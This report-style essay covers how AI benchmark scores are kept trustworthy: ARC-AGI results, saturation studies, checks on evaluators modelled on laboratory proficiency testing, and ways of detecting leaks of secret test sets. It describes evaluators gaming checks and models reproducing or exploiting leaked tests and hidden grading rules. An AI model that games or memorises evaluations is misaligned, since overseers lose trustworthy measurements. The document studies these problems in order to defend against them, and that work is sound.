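Material for such practice was easy to find. By 2024, researchers had released 400,000 additional ARC-like puzzles and a program that generates unlimited new versions of the 400 public training puzzles. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, relied heavily on computer-generated puzzles. This is allowed and requires no access to the hidden set.

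A year later, four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Such scores can take a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in the contest that scored 87.22% on the running leaderboard. It uses a large open model, compressed to fit the contest's hardware, to run several independent agents. The agents write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another component then revises their answers.

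The final winners also scored around 90%, so scores on the running leaderboard don't seem to have been greatly inflated. Comparing each team's running and final scores would be a better check. But a score of 90% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so even this comparison would detect only fairly large overfitting by a single team.

The result also shows that hidden puzzles can become less useful even while they remain hidden. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by December 2026 the leading contest entries had little room left to improve. There is no public evidence that the private puzzles leaked. The systems became good at this type of puzzle through better general ability, practice on the format, or both.

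### ARC-AGI-3 and a 45-point difference in set-up

For the third version, the Foundation replaced the puzzles with short games. A model sees a coloured grid and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a fairly typical successful human player:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Early scores were very low partly because the formula penalizes inefficient play so heavily.

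The Foundation also made the public tasks less like the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 25 public games are easier than the 110 hidden ones, and that the Foundation deliberately left many of the hidden games' mechanics out of them. Practising on the public games should therefore help less. Developers can still invent their own games in the same format and train on those, which the Foundation calls domain-specific overfitting.

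Scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly anyway:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal also reports the 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

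The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that would otherwise be too long. On the same hidden games and at the same "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one.

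*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the harness, the software around the model. But ARC Prize's description of the adapted set-up mentions no hints about the games, so the standard set-up seems to have prevented the model from using an ability it already had. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect from the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

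The difference between 55 and 100 came from memory settings, which is the kind of problem that calibration tasks should reveal. A body that saw one evaluator report 55 and another 100 might instead suspect that someone had leaked the games. The body would have to specify the settings behind its reference value, since either number could be correct for its own set-up.

Other harnesses do contain knowledge of particular games, and their gains are much less reliable. Before release, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the whole public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among those three, so the results show that a harness may help a lot on one new game and not at all on another. They don't clearly support the Foundation's conclusion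 that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones.

It is unknown how much of the rise since March came from general ability and how much from practice on similar games. Results for individual hidden games might help separate the two, but according to a Stanford dataset page also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes such results only for the public games. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model's progress is concentrated in games that resemble something it has seen.

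### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 language model tests and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They advise test designers not to rely on secrecy alone. That advice fits ARC-AGI's history, but only 4 of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to show how much secrecy helps.

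Of the 60 tests, 29 showed high saturation. Even if none of the four private tests had saturated, that result would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so counting saturated tests could not have shown a clear benefit from secrecy, however strong the benefit was. Akhtar and colleagues used a graded index, which contains more information than a count, but four tests are still a very small sample.

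Saturation is also a poor guide to leakage. A private test can saturate without any leak, and a leaked test can remain unsaturated if only one developer has the leaked tasks and its model scores far above the rest. Public and private tests could therefore saturate at similar rates even if the public ones had leaked severely and the private ones not at all.

The index itself compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

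saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

Saturation is close to 1 when the leading models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues count values of at least 0.7 as high. They replace the number of tasks with its square root when calculating the standard error, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This makes a large difference for small tests. Suppose the best model scores 55% on 100 tasks and the fifth-best scores 45%. Their method treats the test as if it had 10 tasks and gives a high saturation of 0.82. Using the actual 100 tasks would
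 give a low value, 0.13.

Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice by using the full number of tasks instead. The tests' ranking by saturation changed little, but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half of the tests are highly saturated therefore depends strongly on the formula.

A test's age and size had the most consistent relationships with saturation. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Older tests have had more exposure, but models have also had more time to improve, and the study can't separate these causes. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error, but larger tests also really can distinguish models that are closer in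 performance.

### A simulated market with private tests

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market because no one can rerun several years of AI development with a different policy on hidden tests. The market had six AI developers, an evaluator, customers, investors, a regulator and the press. Language models made the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator over 40 rounds. Another version used fixed rules instead of language models.

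Each simulated developer has six abilities, such as coding, reasoning and knowledge. A test score is a weighted average of these abilities plus noise. Customers weight the abilities differently, so a developer can score well and still disappoint them. The simulation measures the gap between a test score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble that test.

When language models made the decisions, switching from public to private tests reduced this gap on 10 of the 13 tests and increased it on the other 3, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the fixed-rule version, the gap changed in the same direction as it did with language models on 12 of the 13 tests.

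This happens because a private test in this simulation measures a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version. Suppose a public clinical test gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A developer with 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the same developer scores 65. Its customers are no more satisfied, so the gap between score and satisfaction is larger. On other tests, the private version gives less weight to developers' strengths, so their scores fall and the gap shrinks.

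Dave and colleagues present the results as hypotheses and did not check whether any real private test has shifted in this way. They chose the weights by hand, and with a different starting selection of tests, the clinical and legal tests no longer got worse in the fixed-rule version. The simulation also can't show how well secrecy prevents memorisation, because it uses a single change in the weights to represent leaked tasks, training on similar tasks and deliberately different hidden tasks.

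When Dave and colleagues gave the private tests the same weights as the public ones, privacy had no consistent effect on the gap. The harmful cases came from hidden tests that no longer matched their public descriptions. An owner who replaces 100 programming tasks with new ones that depend more on, say, mathematical reasoning runs the same risk. A model's score could then change by several points without any leak or change in its programming ability.

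## What changes when the evaluator is the one being tested?

An enclave can hide tasks from a model's developer, but an evaluator under test usually still has to handle them, and it could lose customers or official recognition if it fails. Laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends them samples whose values it knows and compares their results with those values. Most of the evidence on how testers behave when they are tested comes from these tests, and applying it to AI evaluators is an inference.

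### Passing without measuring well

The simplest way for an evaluator to pass is to learn the reference value. Someone at the body may accidentally reveal it, or the evaluator may find a published score for the same model on similar tasks.

An evaluator that knows the reference value may not have to change its set-up to pass. Suppose the reference value on 60 tasks is 50, the body accepts any score from 45 to 55, and a fault lowers the evaluator's expected score to 40. On the assumptions used earlier, a single run has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so it passes about 17% of the time. If the evaluator reruns the test up to ten times and reports the first acceptable score, it passes about 84% of the time. The body can prevent this by requiring the evaluator to report the average of exactly ten runs, which would pass only about 0.1% of the time.

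Tuning prompts and tools is harder to police because finding good settings is part of an evaluator's job. Tuning can leave two faults that cancel each other out. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a fifth of correct answers, which turns a score of 50 into 40. The evaluator sees the low score and allows the model extra attempts until it solves 62.5% of the tasks, which brings the reported score back to 50. On a stronger model with a reference value of 90, the same set-up could produce a score of at most 80. Checking each evaluator on two or three models of very different ability would therefore expose many such combinations.

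Evaluators can also copy each other. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) cites a 1985 study that documented evident collusion among doctors' office laboratories in one small area. Copying is especially harmful where the organiser uses the participants' consensus as the right answer, as many laboratory schemes do, because a group that shares a mistake pulls the reference value towards it. An organiser that measures the reference values itself avoids this problem.

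Finally, an evaluator can pass honestly by taking more care than usual. Peterson and Gaensslen describe a 1988 survey in which laboratories reported analysing test samples several times, giving them to a designated analyst, or running them immediately after calibrating the instrument. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* calls it the "averaging problem" when laboratories report the average of several measurements on a test sample but measure ordinary samples only once. An AI evaluator could similarly assign its best engineer to the check and give the model a generous time limit, then test customers' models with the default settings. The ten-run rule has the same drawback unless the evaluator also averages ten runs in its routine work.

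### What ISO/IEC 17043 requires

The international standard for organisers of proficiency tests (ISO/IEC, 2023) could cover AI evaluators, since its definition of a test item includes data sets. It makes the organiser responsible, through legally enforceable agreements, for all information it obtains or creates in running the tests. The organiser's staff and contractors must keep this information confidential. Only people involved in running the scheme may know who the participants are, unless a participant or customer waives this. The organiser's plan must also include arrangements of its own choosing to prevent collusion and falsified results, and procedures for suspected cases.

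The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), contains three other relevant rules. The organiser must have a disclosure policy that stops participants gaining an advantage by learning the values early. It must tell participants to treat test items like routine samples, unless the scheme has a specific reason not to. If it keeps items for another round, it must confirm their values again before sending them out. Organisers had until 31 May 2026 to move to the new edition, according to *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a notice from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies.

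The confidentiality rules bind only the organiser and its staff, so a scheme for AI evaluators would also need a separate contract that forbids evaluators to keep or share the tasks. Hiding participants' identities does little to prevent copying when there are only five evaluators and their staff attend the same meetings. An instruction to treat the check as routine work depends on the evaluator's honesty.

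### Declared and blind samples

In a declared test, the laboratory knows which samples are tests, while in a blind test the organiser disguises them as ordinary work. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared the two using the same blood samples, which were sent both ways to up to 42 certified US laboratories. The laboratories had to measure lead to within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. They missed this target on 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the blind ones.

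In the study's first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on blind samples than on declared ones. Seven would have passed the declared test overall but failed the blind one. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on declared samples, though most of the differences were too small to matter clinically. US rules already required laboratories to attest that they gave test samples no special treatment, so a similar promise from AI evaluators may not achieve much.

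In other studies, the gap between blind and declared scores ranged from very large to almost none. In the drug tests that Peterson and Gaensslen review, laboratories in the 1970s often missed drugs in blind samples that they found in declared ones. One study of US government test data from 1978 to 1980 put blind scores 27 percentage points below declared scores. By the late 1980s the gap was much smaller. A survey of urine drug testing found 99.2% accuracy on declared samples in 1987 and 97% when the organisers repeated it with blind samples two years later. An HIV study published in 1996 examined 6,967 pairs of specimens and found 25 inaccurate results, of which 14 affected only the blind specimen, 9 only the declared one and 2 both.

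Peterson and Gaensslen suggest that better technology and higher standards narrowed the gap, though some studies may have been too small to detect one. Nobody has measured the gap in AI evaluation, but a blind check could find a large one, because AI evaluation today probably has more in common with the drug laboratories of the 1970s.

A gap can also have causes other than extra care. Some laboratories used a cheaper, less sensitive method when a customer did not specify one, much as an AI evaluator might run fewer attempts for a customer with a small budget. Blind samples also pass through reception, labelling and reporting, where other mistakes can happen. These mistakes matter just as much to a customer, so a blind test better reflects the service they will receive.

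A declared test can still reveal serious errors if it is difficult enough. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses commercial tests in which firearms examiners decide whether bullets came from a particular gun. Error rates on these tests are generally 1% or less. But in a 2023 test, three of the four questioned bullets came from a different gun of a similar type, and examiners wrongly declared a match in 19.2% of those comparisons. The president of the company that sells the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. A body that depends on fees from the evaluators it checks would face the same pressure.

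### Dividing 300 tasks among five evaluators

One remedy for copying is to give each evaluator different tasks. Suppose the body has 300 tasks, and each of five evaluators can run 60. The body can give all five the same 60 tasks, divide the 300 into five separate sets, or give each evaluator 20 shared tasks and 40 of their own.

| | Same 60 tasks | 20 shared, 40 separate | Five separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
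| Tasks sent out in the round | 60 | 220 | 300 |
| Tasks still unexposed afterwards | 240 | 80 | 0 |
| Share of another evaluator's tasks that one evaluator could leak | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Standard error of the difference between two evaluators' scores | 2.4 points | 4.9 points | 5.8 points |
| The same after subtracting each set's reference value | 2.4 points | 3.0 points | 3.3 points |

If each of the five evaluators gets a separate set of tasks, one that leaks its set doesn't spoil the check for the other four. The body can also narrow down the source of a leak, because only one evaluator had each task. If all five get the same 60 tasks, a leak before the deadline can spoil the whole round, and any of them could be responsible.

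But separate sets use up the pool much faster. If all five evaluators test the same proprietary model through its developer's API, the developer receives all 300 tasks in one round instead of 60. Dividing the pool therefore means each evaluator sees fewer of the tasks, but the developer sees more. The body can avoid this trade-off by using a model with published weights that each evaluator runs offline.

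How much comparability the body loses depends on what it compares. The standard errors in the table use the earlier assumptions, with each evaluator averaging ten runs. If evaluators use separate task sets, one may get easier tasks than another, and the standard error of the difference between them rises from 2.4 to 5.8 points.

Most of this loss disappears if the body measures a reference value for each set and compares evaluators by how far they miss their own value. An evaluator that scores 55 on a set with a reference value of 56 does better than one that scores 50 on a set with a reference value of 44. If the body also averages ten runs, the standard error is 3.3 points, but it has to run all 300 tasks ten times, which takes 3,000 task runs instead of 600.

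Giving evaluators separate sets can still be unfair if a fault affects only certain tasks. Suppose a short time limit makes the model fail 30 long tasks in the pool, half of which it would otherwise solve. A random set of 60 contains six of these on average, but one evaluator could easily get three and another nine. The same fault would lower the first evaluator's result by about 2.5 points and the second's by about 7.5. The body should therefore spread each type of task evenly across the sets.

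The body that builds the sets should vary their difficulty, because if the sets have similar reference values, an evaluator can pass by copying another's total score. Random sets don't vary enough, since a copied reference value would be within 5 points of the copier's own about two-thirds of the time. If the body builds sets with reference values of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, a value copied from another set is always at least 10 points off.

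The 20 shared tasks help the body find mistakes in the tasks themselves. If four of five evaluators disagree with the body on the same task, the answer key may be wrong. With separate sets, the body would have only one evaluator's result for each task and couldn't easily tell a faulty task from a faulty evaluator.

### Hiding the identity of the reference model

The body can also hide the model's identity from evaluators by passing their requests through its own server under a neutral name, so they can't simply look up the model's published scores. This is weak protection on its own, because an evaluator may recognise the model's style, or run the tasks on several known models and compare the answers.

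It can also make a competent evaluator look bad, because an evaluator can't choose settings to suit a model it doesn't know. Memory settings alone made a huge difference on ARC-AGI-3. The body could supply the settings, but then it would no longer test whether the evaluator can find them.

A more promising idea comes from drug testing, where organisers add different amounts of a drug to their samples. The body's server could secretly replace a random fifth of the model's final answers with plausible wrong ones. A model that normally scores 50 would then have a reference value of 40, and an evaluator that recognised the model and tuned its set-up towards 50 would fail. This is practical for tasks with a single final answer, but much harder for agents that take many steps. Replacing answers also adds some randomness, so the body has to measure the new reference value through the same server.

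### Mixing calibration tasks into routine work

Blind testing is the most direct way to keep evaluators from taking special care because they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent public laboratory in Texas, started a blind programme in 2015. The centre's staff first studied how evidence arrives in each of six sections, so that mock cases would look real (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). A quality division separate from the examiners prepares the cases.

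*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind test cases in the firearms section. The target was about 5% of normal output, or one case a month from mid-2018. The examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer. The programme did not count these answers as errors, and many may have been reasonable because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. The programme had no declared tests for comparison, so it couldn't show whether examiners take less care with ordinary cases.

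Fully blind tests are expensive and can fail. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that blind DNA tests would cost 7 to 50 times as much as declared ones. In their first ten trials, one laboratory recognised the case as a test and two cases were never completed. They also note that blind testing is especially difficult in laboratories with little casework. This is a problem for AI evaluators. At Houston's rate, an evaluator that tests 20 models a year would receive only one mock job in that time, and it might well be suspicious of a new customer.

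Mock jobs also have to stay out of real decisions. Houston's staff keep mock evidence out of a national ballistics database by bypassing the usual entry process. A mock AI evaluation would need a similar safeguard, such as one person at the evaluator who knows about the test and can stop the result from reaching a regulator or the public. Evaluators could agree in advance to blind checks without knowing when they will happen.

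A cheaper option is to hide which tasks are for calibration instead of hiding the purpose of the whole job. The body could commission an ordinary evaluation with 1,200 tasks, of which 60 are calibration tasks. The evaluator may know that some are present but not which ones, so to be sure of giving those 60 special care, it would have to give the same care to 20 times as many tasks. This works only if the calibration tasks look like the others and the evaluator doesn't treat the whole job as a check and take more care with all of it.

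### Locking results before revealing the values

The body should reveal reference values only after every evaluator has submitted its final results, settings and logs. Hashes can make this verifiable even if the parties don't trust each other. Each evaluator publishes a hash of its results before the deadline and the results afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. Someone could easily crack a hash of the score alone by trying every number from 0 to 100, so the evaluator should append a long random number to the score before hashing it. The body can publish a hash of its reference values in the same way, to show that it didn't change them after seeing the results.

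Locking stops evaluators from changing their results later, but they can still share scores before the deadline or tune towards a value they have guessed. For laboratory rounds, ISO/IEC's draft normally requires the final report to include the reference values, which does little harm if the next round uses new samples with different values. An AI body that wants to reuse its tasks cannot disclose these values, even indirectly. Telling an evaluator that its score of 41 was 9 points too low reveals that the reference value is 50.

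The draft lets an organiser omit information from the report for valid reasons. The body could therefore tell evaluators only whether they passed or failed, and give them a separate practice set with published reference values to help them find their own faults.

### Joint exercises by AI institutes

As of December 2026, none of the published joint exercises by the network of AI institutes appears to have checked evaluators in this way. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its first exercise, in November 2024, as a proof of concept. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led it and used a single model. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

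The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the highest share of safe results in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. No institute received a score for how accurately it had measured the models. The exercises therefore resemble what laboratories call a collaborative trial, which examines a method. ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes collaborative trials from proficiency tests because collaborative trials require laboratories already known to be competent.

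The network has since moved towards common methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, finding suitable settings and keeping logs. The description mentions no check against known values. In October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would explore coordinated evaluations. Institutes may have run checks without publishing them, and accreditation bodies may have their own schemes.

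Grading would make such a check difficult for agents. AISI reports that in the third exercise, language models used as graders frequently disagreed with human graders about what the agents had done and could not reliably replace them. A body would have to settle how to grade a task before it could give the task a reference value. Programming tasks with automatic tests are easier to start with, because every evaluator can grade them in exactly the same way.

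## How can anyone tell that a secret set has been compromised?

The owner of a secret set can't search other companies' logs or training data, so it has to infer a leak from how models behave. Every sign of a leak also has innocent explanations, and many ways of checking for a leak involve sending the tasks out again.

### The gap between public and secret scores

ARC Prize compares each model's score on its public tasks with its score on the semi-private ones. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so those scores should inflate first. If the gap then narrows, ARC Prize takes that as a possible sign that the semi-private set is becoming exposed.

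It also uses the gap to check outside entries. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results agree to within 10 points for the first version of ARC-AGI, 3 for the second and 15 for the third. The ranges differ because the relative difficulty of the public and semi-private sets varies by version. The first version's public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones, and the second version's sets are closely matched. In the third version, according to the policy, the public games are harder.

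The technical paper on the third version says the opposite, that the public games are easier. The difference matters because if models normally do better on the secret games, a leak would widen the gap between public and secret scores instead of narrowing it.

The gap between public and secret scores can narrow simply because models improve. Suppose a model's odds of solving a public task are always 1.65 times its odds of solving a secret one. A model that solves 50% of the secret tasks then solves 62% of the public ones, a gap of 12 points. A later model that solves 90% of the secret tasks solves 94% of the public ones, so the gap shrinks to 4 points without any leak. Comparing models with the same public score is more informative. If earlier models that scored 62% on the public tasks all scored about 50% on the secret ones, and a new model with the same public score gets 65% on the secret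 ones, general improvement is a poor explanation for the difference.

But systems also differ a lot in how well they transfer from one set to the other. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives results from 2024, when the semi-private set was new and had hardly had time to leak:

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing system | 42% | 43% | −1 |
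| icecuber, winner of the 2020 contest | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

The two best systems, icecuber and Greenblatt's, had similar public scores, but only icecuber had a gap, of 22 points. An owner who tested icecuber one year and Greenblatt's system the next would have seen the gap disappear on a set that was still secret. ARC Prize suggested four possible causes for the gaps: small sets, contamination of the models, overfitting to the public tasks and uneven difficulty.

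Chance also makes the 3-point range for the second version very strict. With 120 semi-private puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Even if the public score had no error, about half of honest systems at that level would fall outside the range.

The owner can monitor the gap without exposing more tasks, because they already have both scores. Outsiders can monitor it too if the owner publishes both. The gap can reasonably prompt a closer look, but it can't prove a leak.

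### Comparison with a parallel set

A parallel set that nobody has seen is a better comparison, because a leak of the secret tasks can't inflate the score on it. Suppose 10 of the body's 100 tasks leak, and a model that would normally solve 40% of the set now solves all 10 leaked tasks. It would have solved four of them anyway, so its score rises by only 6 percentage points, to 46%.

Two sets of 100 tasks can't reliably reveal a rise of this size, since chance alone produces gaps of up to about 14 points. The body would notice the leak only about 14% of the time. To notice it 80% of the time, it would need the following number of tasks in each set:

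n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.40 · 0.60 + 0.46 · 0.54) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

Larger leaks are much easier to find. If every session sends out the whole set, a leak probably involves all 100 tasks, and a model that has memorised them could raise its score from 40 to nearly 100. However, a model may not learn much from a task that appeared only once in a huge amount of training text. If it learns to solve only a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have failed, its score rises by 15 points, and the body has only slightly better than an even chance of noticing.

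Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a general formula for the smallest share of leaked tasks that a test can find 80% of the time:

smallest share ≈ 2.49 / (e · √m)

Here m is the number of tasks, and e is the difference between the average result on seen and unseen tasks, measured in standard deviations. If a model solves 40% of unseen tasks and every leaked one, e is about 1.22. With 100 secret tasks and 100 fresh ones for comparison, the effective m is 50, so about 29 of the 100 secret tasks must have leaked before the leak can be detected. Even this figure is optimistic, because in all nine experiments that passed the main validity check, the formula underestimated the number of items needed, typically giving about 60% of it.

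The parallel set also has to match in difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends setting aside a randomly chosen part of the tasks when the test is built, which is much less work than writing a matching set years later. The body could write 200 tasks and randomly choose 100 to use. Any difference in difficulty between the halves would then be due to chance, which the standard error already allows for.

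A gap between two matched sets is good evidence that something has affected the secret tasks in particular. The cause could be a leak or adaptive overfitting, and the comparison can't show which. It also misses anything that helps equally with both sets, such as practice on the same format. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which a score can be inflated, and keeping a set private closes only one of them. One that stays open is training on the documents from which the tasks were written.

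The comparison also uses up the parallel set. Once the body has sent the 100 reserve tasks to a developer's API, they are no safer from that developer than the originals. Only the owner can run this check, and only about once per developer.

### Altered versions of the same tasks

An easier way to get fresh tasks is to alter old ones. MaxxBench does this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated MaxxBench's comparison of the original and altered tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both drops could be due to memorisation, but the altered tasks may also be harder. To check, someone would have to run both versions on a model that had never seen the originals.

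Rewording a question without changing its meaning should avoid that problem, but the results are noisy. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on reworded questions about long documents. On one set of questions, score changes ranged from a 33-point drop to a 17-point rise. Memorising the original wording can't explain a rise, so rewording evidently affects scores for other reasons too. A 10-point drop on reworded tasks is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

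### Marker strings

An owner can attach to every task a canary, which is a random string that appears nowhere else. A model that can write out the string has almost certainly trained on text containing it.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, describes how to search a model's output for a marker. A program first looks for the exact marker in everything the model writes, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then looks for near matches, in case the model got a character wrong. The near-match threshold needs to be strict because 22 of this marker's 28 characters spell out the test's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed those and got every random character wrong would still match 79% of the marker.

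The maintainers put the same marker in their public files and on every unpublished task. They argue that if a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had access to the public files, the unpublished tasks must have leaked. But a developer can hardly prove that none of its training data came from a public website. A secret set should therefore have its own marker, which the owner never publishes. If each developer and evaluator gets a different marker, a reproduced marker also shows whose copy leaked.

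Markers can prevent leaks as well as reveal them. The owner can give a developer the marker without the tasks, and the developer can search for it and delete any log or training document that contains it. This works only if the evaluator sends the marker with each task and the developer runs the search. In a blind check, every task in the job has to carry the marker, or the evaluator could use it to pick out the calibration tasks.

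If a model reproduces a private marker, a random string included with the tasks, that is about the strongest evidence of a leak an owner can get. Owners can check for this in closed models too. Failure to reproduce the marker proves little, because a model may not have memorized a random string that appeared once in its training data, and someone who copied a task may have left the marker out.

### Getting a model to recite the test

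The continuation experiments in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for memorised tasks without needing a marker. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples along with each question and switched off the signals that normally end an answer, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. A program compared everything after the answer with the rest of the test. It counted a task as leaked only if the model had reproduced the full question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Tasks already in the prompt did not count.

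The study covered 20 public tests. These are the shares of tasks that each model recited on six of them:

| Public test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
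| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The researchers then marked every recited task as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from about 85 to 69, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are probably too low, since ERNIE might have solved some of those tasks without having seen them.

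A model that can recite a whole question with its answer has probably seen it before, but WinoGrande is an exception. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one can work out the other. This explains why all four models reproduce its questions at similar rates. The owner of a secret set should therefore check whether its tasks can be predicted from each other before treating recitation as evidence of a leak.

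The strict matching also misses leaks. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, an extended edition of the same problems, so a small difference in wording or reference code can hide exposure. The researchers say that finding no matches does not show that the training data were clean.

These were public tests, and the models were base models that anyone can run without restrictions. A secret set is likely to leak differently. A public test is often stored in one file, so a model can learn the order of its questions, but an API log may store each task as a separate request. A model trained on such logs might memorize all 100 tasks and still not produce the next task when given the one before it. The owner could instead give the model the first half of a task and check whether it completes the rest. The owner can do this safely by running each new model with available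 weights offline. A match would show that the tasks had leaked, but the lack of a match would be little evidence about closed models.

### Probing closed models

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that closed models can also recite tests. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

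This method suits public tests much better than secret ones. The questioning model, GPT-5, received the description, the correct fix and the tests for every task, and its questions gave hints to the models being tested. An owner who used this method on a secret set would send the answers to one developer and parts of the tasks to several others. Running the questioning model offline would keep the answers from the first developer, but the questions would still reveal parts of the tasks to the others.

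A model's output can also reveal that it has seen a task's hidden material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked whether models mention rules that appear only in a task's hidden grading tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and its predecessor did so on one. Some of these may have been good guesses. One task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden rules were the ranges of the four voices, which harmony textbooks cover. Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier found stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

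An owner could add an arbitrary requirement to the hidden tests, such as an odd file name that doesn't affect the score. If a model used that name without being told it, the model would almost certainly have seen the tests. This check doesn't expose the tasks any further, because the evidence appears in ordinary runs.

### Statistical tests for memorised text

Some methods try to detect whether a model was trained on a text even when it can't recite the text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. The most reliable method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the suspect texts with those it assigns to a matched set it wasn't trained on. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when the two sets came from the same source, but gave false alarms when the sets differed.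 The method requires the model's probabilities for each word, which many developers don't provide. The experiments used 2,000 texts per collection.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The tester has a model predict the next word or word fragment of a text, with and without three similar texts placed before it. The extra texts usually help the model predict new material but tend to interfere with its recall of memorised material. In tests on 11 open base models, a collection the model had trained on scored higher than one it hadn't trained on about 95% of the time.

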